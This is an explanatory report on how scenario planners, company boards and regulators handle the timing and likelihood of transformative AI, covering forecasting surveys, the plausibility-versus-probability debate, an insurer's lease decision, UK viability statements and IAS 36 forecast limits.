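# How corporate and government scenario planning handles transformative AI

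## What do scenario planners do, and what is transformative AI?

Organisations use scenario planning to prepare for futures they cannot predict. Planners write a small number of contrasting descriptions of the world some years ahead and work out how a strategy, budget or investment would fare in each. American military analysts and French government planners developed the method in the 1950s. Companies, ministries and consultancies have since applied it to oil prices, climate policy, spaceflight and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

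### The planners' vocabulary

Suppose the board of an insurance company must decide whether to sign a fifteen-year lease on a new headquarters. The company has 4,000 office staff, most of whom handle claims.

Scenario planning is one kind of *foresight*, which Cass-Beggs, Markle and colleagues at the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit describe as a structured way of exploring possible changes and what they imply for decisions today. At the insurer, two analysts might do this work, briefing the board every spring on how customers, regulators and technology are changing. *Forecasting* is narrower and means stating what will happen by a given date, or how likely it is. The insurer's finance department makes a forecast when it puts an 80 per cent chance on needing at least 3,800 desks in 2031. A *scenario* is a coherent description of one possible future. Planners use scenarios to test a plan and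 usually don't attach probabilities to them. In one of the insurer's scenarios, most customers in 2031 get their cover automatically with a car or a house, few ever contact the company, and half the desks are empty.

Scenarios also differ from forecasts in that their writers can change how the system being studied works. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook for civil servants, most forecasting models project past trends forward. Analysts can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get high, middle and low results, but the picture of how the system works stays fixed, so the results become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

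The *planning horizon* is the period that a plan, assessment or scenario set covers. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out a method developed for the US Army at RAND, an American policy research institute. Planners list the assumptions on which a plan rests and ask which of them could fail. Any assumption could fail eventually, so the horizon determines which failures the planners examine. The insurer's strategy runs for five years. If its analysts think that software could not take over claims work before 2035, that possibility falls outside the horizon and is left off the list, even though the lease would run for fifteen years.

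A *critical uncertainty* is a very important factor whose outcome is very uncertain. Planners use these factors as the axes of a scenario set. For the insurer, one is whether regulators will let software refuse a claim that no person has reviewed. A *tail scenario* is one that planners consider unlikely but very consequential. In the insurer's, software handles almost every claim within three years and the company needs 300 staff. A *signpost* is an observable development that shows which scenario the world is moving towards, such as the first regulator's approval of claims decisions without human review. A *trigger point* is a threshold, set in advance, at which a stated action or review must begin. The insurer's board might resolve to reopen the lease decision within thirty days of any competitor reporting that software settles half its claims unaided. Planners hope to end up with a *robust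 strategy*, one that does acceptably well in many scenarios though it may be best in none. A five-year lease with an option to extend would cost the insurer more per year but leave it in an acceptable position either way.

Dewar and colleagues describe an example from the oil company Shell, taken from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning there. In the 1980s Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to draw gas from the Troll field, off Norway. The case for building it depended on gas prices staying where they had been for nearly ten years. Shell's planners saw that cheap Soviet supplies could push prices down if warmer relations ended an informal agreement among European countries to take no more than 35 per cent of their gas and oil from the Soviet Union. They wrote a scenario, "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union reformed and opened to the West,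 and identified people whose rise would be a sign of it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Dewar and colleagues note that Schwartz gives no specifics on how Shell responded when the scenario came about.

### From Herman Kahn to government foresight units

Futurists disagree about when their field began. *When Did It Start?* (2019) dates it to 1945, because that December the US Army Air Forces began Project RAND and so made the formal study of the future a permanent activity. Their commander, Hap Arnold, had asked the engineer Theodore von Kármán in 1944 for a report on the research the air force would need, and wanted such work to continue in peacetime. The project became a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company in 1946 and an independent non-profit organisation, today's RAND, in 1948.

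Herman Kahn, a physicist, joined RAND in 1947. As Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recounts, nuclear planners had to rely on theory because nobody had fought the kind of war they expected. Kahn responded by writing accounts of the future as though people living in it had written them, and he called these scenarios. In 1961 he left to found the Hudson Institute, where he applied the technique to social and economic questions. Over the same years, the French planner Gaston Berger was developing *la prospective*, in which scenarios instead described futures that a government might want to bring about.

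Pierre Wack, a French executive at Shell, brought the method into business in the early 1970s, and Shell's reputation for having been ready for the 1973 oil shock did much to spread it. Consultants were already selling it. The Stanford Research Institute in California, now SRI, formalised the technique for clients that included Shell, ARCO and DuPont, and says on its own web page, *Scenario planning*, that it was among the first to do so. Former RAND staff founded the Institute for the Future, and one of them later started another consultancy, The Futures Group. By the 2000s there were so many versions of the method that *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeated another writer's complaint of "methodological chaos". There is still no single standard procedure, so it is risky to generalise about what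 scenario planning does or fails to do.

Scenario planners today work in company strategy departments, consultancies, universities and government offices, and they write mostly for boards, ministers and senior officials. Some companies now plan with scenarios because regulators expect it. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies, most of which disclosed little about how they had built or used the scenarios. In Britain the Government Office for Science advises the prime minister and cabinet and trains civil servants in foresight. Departments can also hire outside help from 35 approved suppliers, according to the office's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025). Canada, Singapore and Finland have foresight bodies of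 their own, and the OECD runs a network where such units share their experience.

In July 2026 the same British office published five scenarios for AI in 2030. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes them as ranging from slower progress than expected to a take-off with large economic effects.

### Why planners ask what is plausible

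An actuary cannot predict whose house will burn down next year, but can use records of many past fires to estimate how many houses will, and set the price of insurance accordingly. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight proposed using the word "risk" only for chances that can be calculated this way, and "uncertainty" for the rest.

*Deep uncertainty* is a more recent term for the hardest cases. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the main forces in a system interact, the probabilities of the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. The future of AI meets all three conditions. Researchers dispute whether AI systems will speed up AI research enough to cause runaway progress, their forecast dates for transformative AI are decades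 apart, and people differ widely on how to weigh faster growth against lost jobs.

When no one has a probability that others will accept, planners usually apply a weaker test and ask whether a future is plausible. Dewar and colleagues tell planners to list possible changes without guessing which will happen. A change belongs on the list if it would be a departure from today, is plausible within the planning horizon and bears on the organisation's plans. They warn that technologists in particular tend to underestimate how quickly change can come. They also cite the Swiss watchmakers, who produced the first digital watch, decided it had little to do with their trade, and lost much of the market to Japan.

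Scenario planners also have a practical reason not to assign probabilities, which is that managers who see them tend to plan for the most likely scenario and forget the others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), makes a comparison with defence planning, where officials may disagree about how likely a conflict over Taiwan is but prepare for one anyway.

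Ruling out a future as implausible amounts to giving it a very low probability without stating the number. When a list of vulnerable assumptions grows too long, Dewar and colleagues advise cutting it by risk, which is roughly the importance of an assumption times the probability that it fails. They also urge planners to delay the cutting as long as they can, and they give an example from the army's own planning. For decades the army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed in several ways, and the one that happened, the disappearance of the Soviet threat, would not have looked like the most plausible. Whether planners should put an explicit probability on transformative AI is disputed.

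### Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effects on the economy and society would be comparable to or greater than those of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave nearly this definition in 2016, but also allowed comparison with the agricultural revolution. Forecasters who need a measurable definition often use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work instead.

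*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. This definition follows the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues adopt a similar one, but note that it leaves open which tasks count and how many make "most". Others define AGI differently. Some forecasters make predictions only about systems that match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. One group of researchers scores systems against a psychological model of a well-educated adult's abilities. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, scored 57 per cent.

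AGI is defined by what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. In principle, someone could test for AGI on the day it is built, but nobody can confirm transformative AI until its effects are under way, so a planner who waits for confirmation will be late. Neither guarantees the other. An AGI that stayed inside one laboratory would change little at first, and Sarma and colleagues point out that systems well short of AGI could already be dangerous in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

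### Capability, use and social change

Distinguishing three events avoids much confusion about dates. A *capability* appears when a system can first do a task, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when that ability is part of products and working routines that many people use. *Social change* begins when the effects become measurable at scale in productivity, employment or national security. For the insurer, the capability would be a demonstration that a system can settle disputed claims, deployment would be the purchase of such systems across the industry, and social change would be a fall in office employment that shows up in national statistics.

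Sarma and colleagues, who use this division, observe that computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast social change. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 2116. Part of the 69-year gap comes from the time that deployment takes, and part comes from how the survey worded its questions.

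It is uncertain how long the gaps will be for AI. When American factories adopted electric power, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to follow. But a company can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and sufficiently capable systems might help speed up their own adoption. The electrical case is therefore weak evidence that AI will have similarly long delays.

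Which event matters depends on what is being planned. Someone responsible for computer security has to react to what AI systems can do, because an attacker needs only one working system. An education ministry can follow the labour market and will have more warning. In war games that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

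### The planning problem

A plan covers a set period and a few possible futures, all of which rest on assumptions that planners seldom write down. The insurer's planners, for example, assume that handling claims requires people. Transformative AI might arrive suddenly, on a date nobody knows, and overturn several such assumptions at once. That would make it a *discontinuity*, a change too sudden or large to predict by extending past trends. The planners could miss it by assuming it will come after the period their plan covers, or by accepting that it might come sooner but leaving it out of their scenarios as too extreme. Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, put AGI one to four years away, which is within an ordinary five-year strategy. Other forecasters expect it to take decades, and if they are right, an insurer that gave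 up its offices and dismissed its claims staff now would ruin a sound business needlessly.

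## How likely is transformative AI, and should planners put a number on it?

A company that classifies transformative AI as "low probability" has made a forecast without saying which event it means or by what date. Forecasters who specify both give chances for the next few years that range from very small to better than even. The most recent expert panel puts the chance over the fifteen years of the insurer's lease at roughly one in five or higher, depending on the question.

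### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts come from people with different knowledge and interests. The 2047 and 2116 dates given earlier come from 2,778 AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the spring 2026 round. The website Metaculus combines forecasts from members of the public, who revise them as news comes in.

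Other researchers base their forecasts on *compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known of these forecasts in 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take to match a human brain and projected when a developer could afford it. Estimates of the brain's capacity vary by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes in these inputs can shift the forecast by decades.

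Company leaders have seen systems that outsiders haven't, but they also raise money on the promise of rapid progress. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of very fast AI development. The group's newest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 10 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2047 |
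| Same survey | Machines could do every occupation | 10 per cent by 2037, 50 per cent by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April to May 2026 | A commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90 per cent or more of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80 per cent before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050 |
| Superforecasters, same survey | Same event | 80 per cent before 2100; if it happens, median year 2047 |
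| Metaculus users, early 2026, as Sarma and colleagues report | AGI by the site's own, less demanding criteria | Median about 2033 |
| Compute-based models, from the same review | AGI | About 2050 in Cotra's 2020 report; around 2030 with updated trends |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, January 2026, from the same review | AI at Nobel laureate level in several fields | Within one to two years |
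| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |

The label "low-probability" is hard to defend for a lease that runs to 2041. The institute's experts gave a median 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a median 25 per cent chance that it arrives by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a crude estimate of 20 per cent. The same panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, which is closer to what "transformative" means, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance of level 9 or above, and superforecasters gave 31.5 per cent. If the industrial revolution belongs with agriculture on that scale, these forecasters gave transformative AI about a one in three chance by 2040.

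The disagreement is much wider over a five-year strategy. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters gave AGI a 1 per cent chance by 2030. Lifland and colleagues now give an even more capable system roughly an even chance by the end of 2027. Their definition is stricter than the institute's, requiring AI to beat top human experts at virtually every task, yet they still expect it decades sooner. The two groups therefore disagree about how soon AI will reach these capabilities, as well as about definitions.

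### How wording moves the date

The 69-year gap between the 2023 survey's two dates is puzzling, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Slow deployment cannot explain much of the gap, because the question was about when machines could do every job, not when employers would use them to do it. Many respondents presumably pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation".

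Sarma and colleagues report that even rewording a question about the same event can move the median by ten to fifteen years. Analysts must also choose how to fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, and how to combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations and arrived at a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. A planner who quotes only "2047" has picked one of the earlier dates among several defensible summaries.

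### Which way the forecasts have moved

Most revisions have brought the forecast date closer. The Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) quotes a 2025 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that it now expected this within a year.

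The *AI 2027* team has revised its forecasts in both directions. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI overtaking the best human coders in early 2027. By the end of 2025 the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of late 2029 for a similar milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that median earlier, to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

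METR, a research group that tests AI systems, then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had shown less than a 4 per cent chance of that much acceleration by November 2026. They all now expect that an AI system able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

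Other forecasters have had similar surprises. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, now at METR, predicted the *task time horizon* that the best AI system would reach by December. This is the length of the tasks a system can complete at a given success rate, here 50 per cent, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. Her median forecast was 24 hours, up from about five at the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she reports that the forecast looked much too conservative by early March, because a model released soon after she made it had already reached about 12 hours. However, METR's tests contain few tasks that long, and the uncertainty range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

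Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, made a broader comparison of predictions with eighteen months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers had also underestimated it. Company leaders had expected progress somewhat too soon. What they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standing in about 2054, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

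This evidence is about short-range forecasts of capability. It makes a later date like 2050 look somewhat too late, but it doesn't show by how much, because errors in forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to an event that depends on every desk-based occupation. Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most had expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

### The sceptics' case

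Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest sceptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Adoption requires organisations to rewrite procedures, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and it is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Products also improve through use. Developers of self-driving cars expanded their service area by area as they gathered evidence of safety, which more compute could not have supplied in advance. In a follow-up essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they deny that any threshold of capability would bring sudden economic effects.

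Some data support them. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools took 19 per cent longer to finish their work but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. A study of Danish workers found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. AI systems have improved greatly since both studies, so the continued absence of large effects in 2026 is stronger evidence. Advocates of rapid change reply that the lag proves little, because electricity also transformed industry only after a lag.

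Other sceptics doubt the technology itself. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan, and that human-level AI will need a different design. Sarma and colleagues also point out that developers may run out of good public text for training between 2026 and 2032. And forecasters have tended to place AGI fifteen to twenty-five years away, whatever the year of the forecast, although the dataset behind that observation is small.

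The November revisions drew objections. Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's report, but argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that it measures the automation of AI research and not the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to a system that beats experts in every field. That step may depend on collecting data from many kinds of work, which faster AI research would not supply. He also suspects that extra compute for experiments explains part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, records many sceptics as well as prominent people who moved their forecasts earlier, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

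The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. In a joint article for *Asterisk* magazine in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until something like strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. They still disagree mostly about whether and when such a system will arrive. Since early 2025, capabilities have developed more as the forecasters who expected rapid progress predicted, but adoption, on which the insurer's need for desks depends, has so far been closer to what the sceptics expected.

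### Plausibility or probability

A planning team that had printed "under 4 per cent" in August would have had to revise the figure in November. Scenario planners who refuse to use numbers have this kind of episode in mind, and both the OECD and the UK government left probabilities out of their AI scenarios. Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin examined the refusal in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014). Assigning probabilities requires a defined set of outcomes and some basis for weighing them, but scenario planners work on cases where the set itself is in doubt. A detailed story will almost certainly not come true exactly as written, and three or four stories do not cover everything that could happen, so it makes little sense to divide 100 per cent among them.

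Ramírez and Selin are wary of plausibility too. People tend to find a scenario plausible when it fits their existing beliefs, which scenario exercises are meant to disturb. They suggest paying attention to whether scenarios make users uncomfortable and expose gaps in their knowledge. By that standard, a scenario of very rapid AI progress could be worth including because the board finds it hard to accept.

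Leaving out a probability becomes a problem when the board has to spend money. Suppose the insurer's fifteen-year lease costs £10 million a year, and a five-year lease with an option to extend costs £1 million a year more, or £5 million over its term. If software takes over the claims work, the flexible lease saves ten years of rent on empty floors, or £100 million. The extra cost is worth paying if the chance of that happening is above 5 per cent. The expected saving is £1 million at a 1 per cent chance and £30 million at 30 per cent. Planners could call the scenario "plausible" at either probability, and directors who get no figure will supply their own, probably without telling one another.

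This calculation also partly resolves the problem of false precision. The board does not need to choose between 20 and 35 per cent, because both are far above the break-even point of 5 per cent. A range and a break-even point are enough, and they are easier to defend than a single figure. The board should not simply use the panel's figures for AGI, though, since AGI could exist for years before the insurer's claims department shrank.

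Sarma and colleagues take a middle position. They would prepare for AI scenarios as defence planners do, without first settling the odds, but they want quantitative forecasts to inform the scenarios. They add that forecasters would help more by estimating the chance of an event under each policy, because a single figure such as 20 per cent does not show whether a given policy would raise or lower it. Preparing without agreed odds seems sound for contingency plans that cost little. When preparing for one future takes money from preparing for another, planners need at least a rough probability to weigh the two.

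### Why detailed stories seem more likely

Scenarios can distort the estimates that a board would need. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, which includes it. Yet the first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent, and the second group's was 0.47 per cent. The invasion gave forecasters a cause for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

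Tversky and Derek Koehler later studied a related error, the *unpacking effect*, in which people's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole. They asked one group of students for the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 per cent.

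In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, described tests of how scenario exercises affect probability estimates. He had specialists work through branching scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might secede, and judge the likelihood of each branch. Their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes rose until they added up to more than 100 per cent. Experts with flexible, self-critical habits of thought, who were usually the better forecasters, were more susceptible because they found it easy to imagine how each story could happen.

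*AI 2027* could easily have this effect, because it narrates events almost month by month. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland acknowledges that vague statements are more likely to come true, but says detail is valuable even when a particular detail is unlikely. A scenario set with three detailed versions of gradual adoption and one line on something faster would also inflate the perceived likelihood of gradual adoption. Planners can limit the effect by collecting probability estimates before anyone reads the scenarios, and by checking that the estimates for competing outcomes add up to 100 per cent.

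### Attaching forecasting questions to scenarios

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners first write scenarios in the usual way. They then ask what would happen in the next months or years if the world were heading toward each one, and turn the answers for each scenario into a cluster of questions with clear deadlines and outcomes. Forecasters put probabilities on the questions and revise them as news arrives. No one has to estimate the odds of a whole scenario directly, and scoring the forecasts shows which forecasters deserve attention. Planners may also get earlier warning, because forecasts can change before the events happen.

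Suppose the insurer's analysts had tried this in autumn 2025. They have two scenarios for 2030: in "Takeover" software handles nearly all office work, and in "Assistant" it makes clerks faster. To start, they give Takeover a 10 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. They write four questions, and this time the answers are known:

- Will METR measure a task time horizon above three hours, at an 80 per cent success rate, by the end of 2026? It did so in May, with a preview of an Anthropic model.
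- Will OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026? They had passed $100 billion by July.
- Will workers use AI for more than 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025? The figure was 5.7 per cent.
- Will AI have a large effect on overall employment by autumn 2026? It did not.

The analysts must judge how much more likely each answer would be under Takeover than under Assistant. Say they settle on 2 for the time horizon, 2 for revenue, 1.5 for use at work and 0.75 for the lack of an effect on employment. Multiplying these gives 4.5, so the odds become 4.5 to 9, and the probability of Takeover rises from 10 to 33 per cent. But revenue and time horizons both rise when models improve, so counting them separately counts the same evidence twice. Giving them a single factor of 2 lowers the total to 2.25 and the probability of Takeover to 20 per cent.

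The factors are still opinions, and a different team would choose others, but a director can now see which judgement the result depends on and challenge it. A cluster also has to include questions about adoption. If the analysts had asked only about capability and revenue, none of their results would have counted in favour of Assistant.

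## How do organisations decide how far ahead to plan?

The insurer's analysts set their two scenarios in 2030 because the company's strategy ended that year. Planners often take their horizon from a cycle that already exists for some other purpose. The insurer has several such cycles. Its budget runs for one year, its bonus scheme for three, its strategy for five and its lease for fifteen. Its auditors look at the next twelve months, while its actuaries estimate payments to badly injured claimants over several decades.

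### Budgets, debts, pay and buildings

Most strategic plans start from the budget. The finance department prepares next year's figures in detail and adds two to four years in less detail, and the board approves the plan. A company with debt extends its plan to the date of its next large repayment, because lenders and directors want to know whether the company can meet it. The soft drinks maker A.G. Barr reported in 2021 that it had £60 million of unused credit facilities, £40 million of which would expire within the period it was assessing. Refinancing moves the next repayment date further away and weakens this reason to look further ahead.

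Managers' tenure and pay also affect how far ahead organisations plan. Chief executives of large listed companies typically stay for roughly five to seven years, and their share awards often depend on three years of results. The UK Corporate Governance Code, which sets standards for listed companies, recommends that executives wait at least five years in total before selling such shares. Some evidence suggests that these dates affect decisions. In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found that American companies slowed the growth of their research and capital spending when more of the chief executive's shares were about to become saleable.

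Long-lived assets, by contrast, give organisations a reason to plan further ahead. EDF, the French electricity company, designed the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in England to run for 60 years, so its case for building the plant depends on electricity prices late in this century. The insurer's fifteen-year lease also gives it a reason to look ahead, though over a shorter period. But the people who sign for such assets are often not the people who write the strategy, so a five-year plan can include a fifteen-year commitment only as a rent expense.

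Survey evidence on the length of strategic plans is thin. *Focusing Capital on the Long Term*, a 2014 *Harvard Business Review* article by Dominic Barton and Mark Wiseman, reported the best-known figures. In a McKinsey survey of more than 1,000 directors and senior executives, 44 per cent said they used a horizon of less than three years in setting strategy, and 73 per cent said it should be more than three. The respondents were describing their own habits, and McKinsey, which Barton then led, sells advice on strategy. Company filings are better evidence because directors have to commit to a period in public and give reasons for it.

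### Viability statements

Directors of British companies make two declarations about the future in their annual reports. The older one is about *going concern*, the assumption that the company will stay in business. Directors must look at least twelve months ahead from the date they approve the accounts. According to 2025 guidance from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates company reporting and audit in Britain, they should look further if, for example, a large loan falls due soon after that period. The FRC revised the guidance in November 2026, but *FRC updates going concern reporting guidance* (Umesh, 2026) reports only minor editorial changes.

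The other declaration is the *viability statement*, which entered the UK Corporate Governance Code in 2014. The board must explain how it has assessed the company's prospects, over what period, and why it considers that period appropriate. It must also state whether it reasonably expects the company to keep operating and pay its debts throughout. Listed companies can depart from the Code if they explain why. The Code does not set a number of years, but official guidance has long been that the period should nearly always be significantly longer than twelve months.

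Boards have mostly used this freedom to choose three years. The FRC's *Going Concern and Viability Statements* (September 2021) covered 30 annual reports, 27 of which contained a viability statement. Twenty of those companies chose three years, four chose five years, two chose two years and one chose ten. The sample was small, and the reviewers had picked ten of the 30 reports because the accounts already showed difficult judgements or serious doubts about going concern. But the pattern was similar in the FRC's 2024 review of 100 companies, where 78 used three years, 18 used five, two used four and two used seven.

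All but two of the 27 companies in 2021 gave a reason for their choice, and the FRC found about three in ten of the explanations inadequate. Boards that chose three years mostly pointed to their budgets and strategic plans. The regulator does not accept this as sufficient on its own, understandably, since it explains one number by citing another. Boards should also consider when their debts fall due, the type and maturity of their business, and how long its investments take. The housebuilder Vistry gave a better explanation, choosing five years because its average development takes that long.

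Other companies had prepared detailed cash-flow forecasts covering more than three years to support other figures in their accounts, yet assessed their viability over only three. Three companies had shortened their assessment periods because the pandemic had made the future uncertain. Directors understandably prefer a shorter period because they must put their names to the statement and can be more confident about a nearer date. But this defeats the purpose of the assessment, because the regulator wants boards to test the company against realistic "what if" cases, which are most useful when the future is hard to predict.

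The price-comparison company MoneySuperMarket gave three reasons for planning three years ahead. It argued that its technology lasts about three years, that it has few long-term contracts and so cannot easily forecast revenue beyond that, and that it could cut costs enough within three years to make up for a large fall in revenue. The argument about costs is the strongest, because a company that can adapt quickly needs less advance warning. A power company could not adapt as quickly. The argument about forecasting is weaker, because a scenario does not require a forecast.

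A short period can also leave out a risk that the board has already recognised. Seven companies in the 2021 sample named climate change as a principal risk, but only two included it in their viability scenarios. AI could be treated the same way, because including a risk in its framework does not oblige a board to work out how that risk would affect the company's cash. Of 100 companies in the newest sample, 95 mentioned AI and 68 considered it within their risk frameworks, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026).

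In 2021 the British government proposed lengthening the period through a compulsory "resilience statement", with a five-year medium-term section and a further section on the longer term, but it later withdrew the plan. The regulator still encourages boards to describe their prospects over a long period before making the formal viability statement over a shorter one. Few companies face consequences for not doing so. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton reviewed 350 large listed companies in *Are boards sticking to tried and tested governance methods* and judged 98 per cent of viability statements sufficient, but concluded that boards put past performance ahead of future stability. The government's latest consultation, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Modernising corporate reporting* (2026), closed on 30 November and aims to reduce the reporting burden, so a longer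 compulsory period looks unlikely.

### The five-year limit in IAS 36

Viability statements stop at the end of their period. Accounting rules for valuing assets instead fill in the years beyond it with an assumption.

International Accounting Standard 36 (IAS 36) prevents companies from listing an asset in their accounts at more than they could recover by using or selling it. To find an asset's value in use, managers estimate the cash it will bring in and discount each future amount to what it is worth today. *Measuring recoverable amount*, the Australian Accounting Standards Board's text of the rule, limits the detailed budgets and forecasts behind this estimate to five years, unless managers can justify a longer period. For later years, they extrapolate at a steady or declining growth rate, unless they can justify a rising one. The rate normally may not exceed the long-term average for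 the product, industry or country.

The limit is sensible because reliable detailed forecasts rarely exist beyond five years, and without it managers could avoid writing down a failing business by promising strong results in year eight. Companies must also disclose the forecast period, the growth rate assumed after it and the reasons for any period over five years, according to Grant Thornton's *IAS 36 presentation and disclosure*.

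Still, most of the value can lie in the part that nobody has forecast in detail. Suppose the insurer has bought a smaller rival that should bring in £10 million next year. Cash flows grow by 2 per cent a year indefinitely, and the insurer discounts them at 9 per cent. The value of the whole stream is the first year's cash divided by the difference between the two rates:

£10 million ÷ (0.09 − 0.02) = £143 million

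The first five years contribute only £40 million of this. The other £103 million, or 72 per cent, comes from assuming that 2 per cent growth continues. If cash flows instead shrank by 10 per cent a year from year six, the business would be worth about £74 million with the same five-year forecast. The rule permits declining growth, so the insurer could use the lower figure. In practice, it would need a reason to expect the decline, and a five-year strategy is unlikely to provide one.

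Under IAS 36, managers must also leave out cash flows from improving an asset or from restructuring that they have not yet committed to. The insurer therefore could not count the savings from replacing its rival's claims staff with software until it had committed to the change.

### Insurance and bank rules

Financial supervisors want to know whether a firm could survive a shock, so they usually choose a planning period long enough for the damage to appear.

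| Test | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capital requirement for insurers in the EU and UK | One year | Whether the insurer holds enough capital to absorb all but the worst 1 in 200 outcomes |
| US Federal Reserve's bank stress test | Nine quarters | Whether capital stays above the minimum through a severe recession |
| European Banking Authority's stress test | Three years | How much capital banks would have left after a severe recession |
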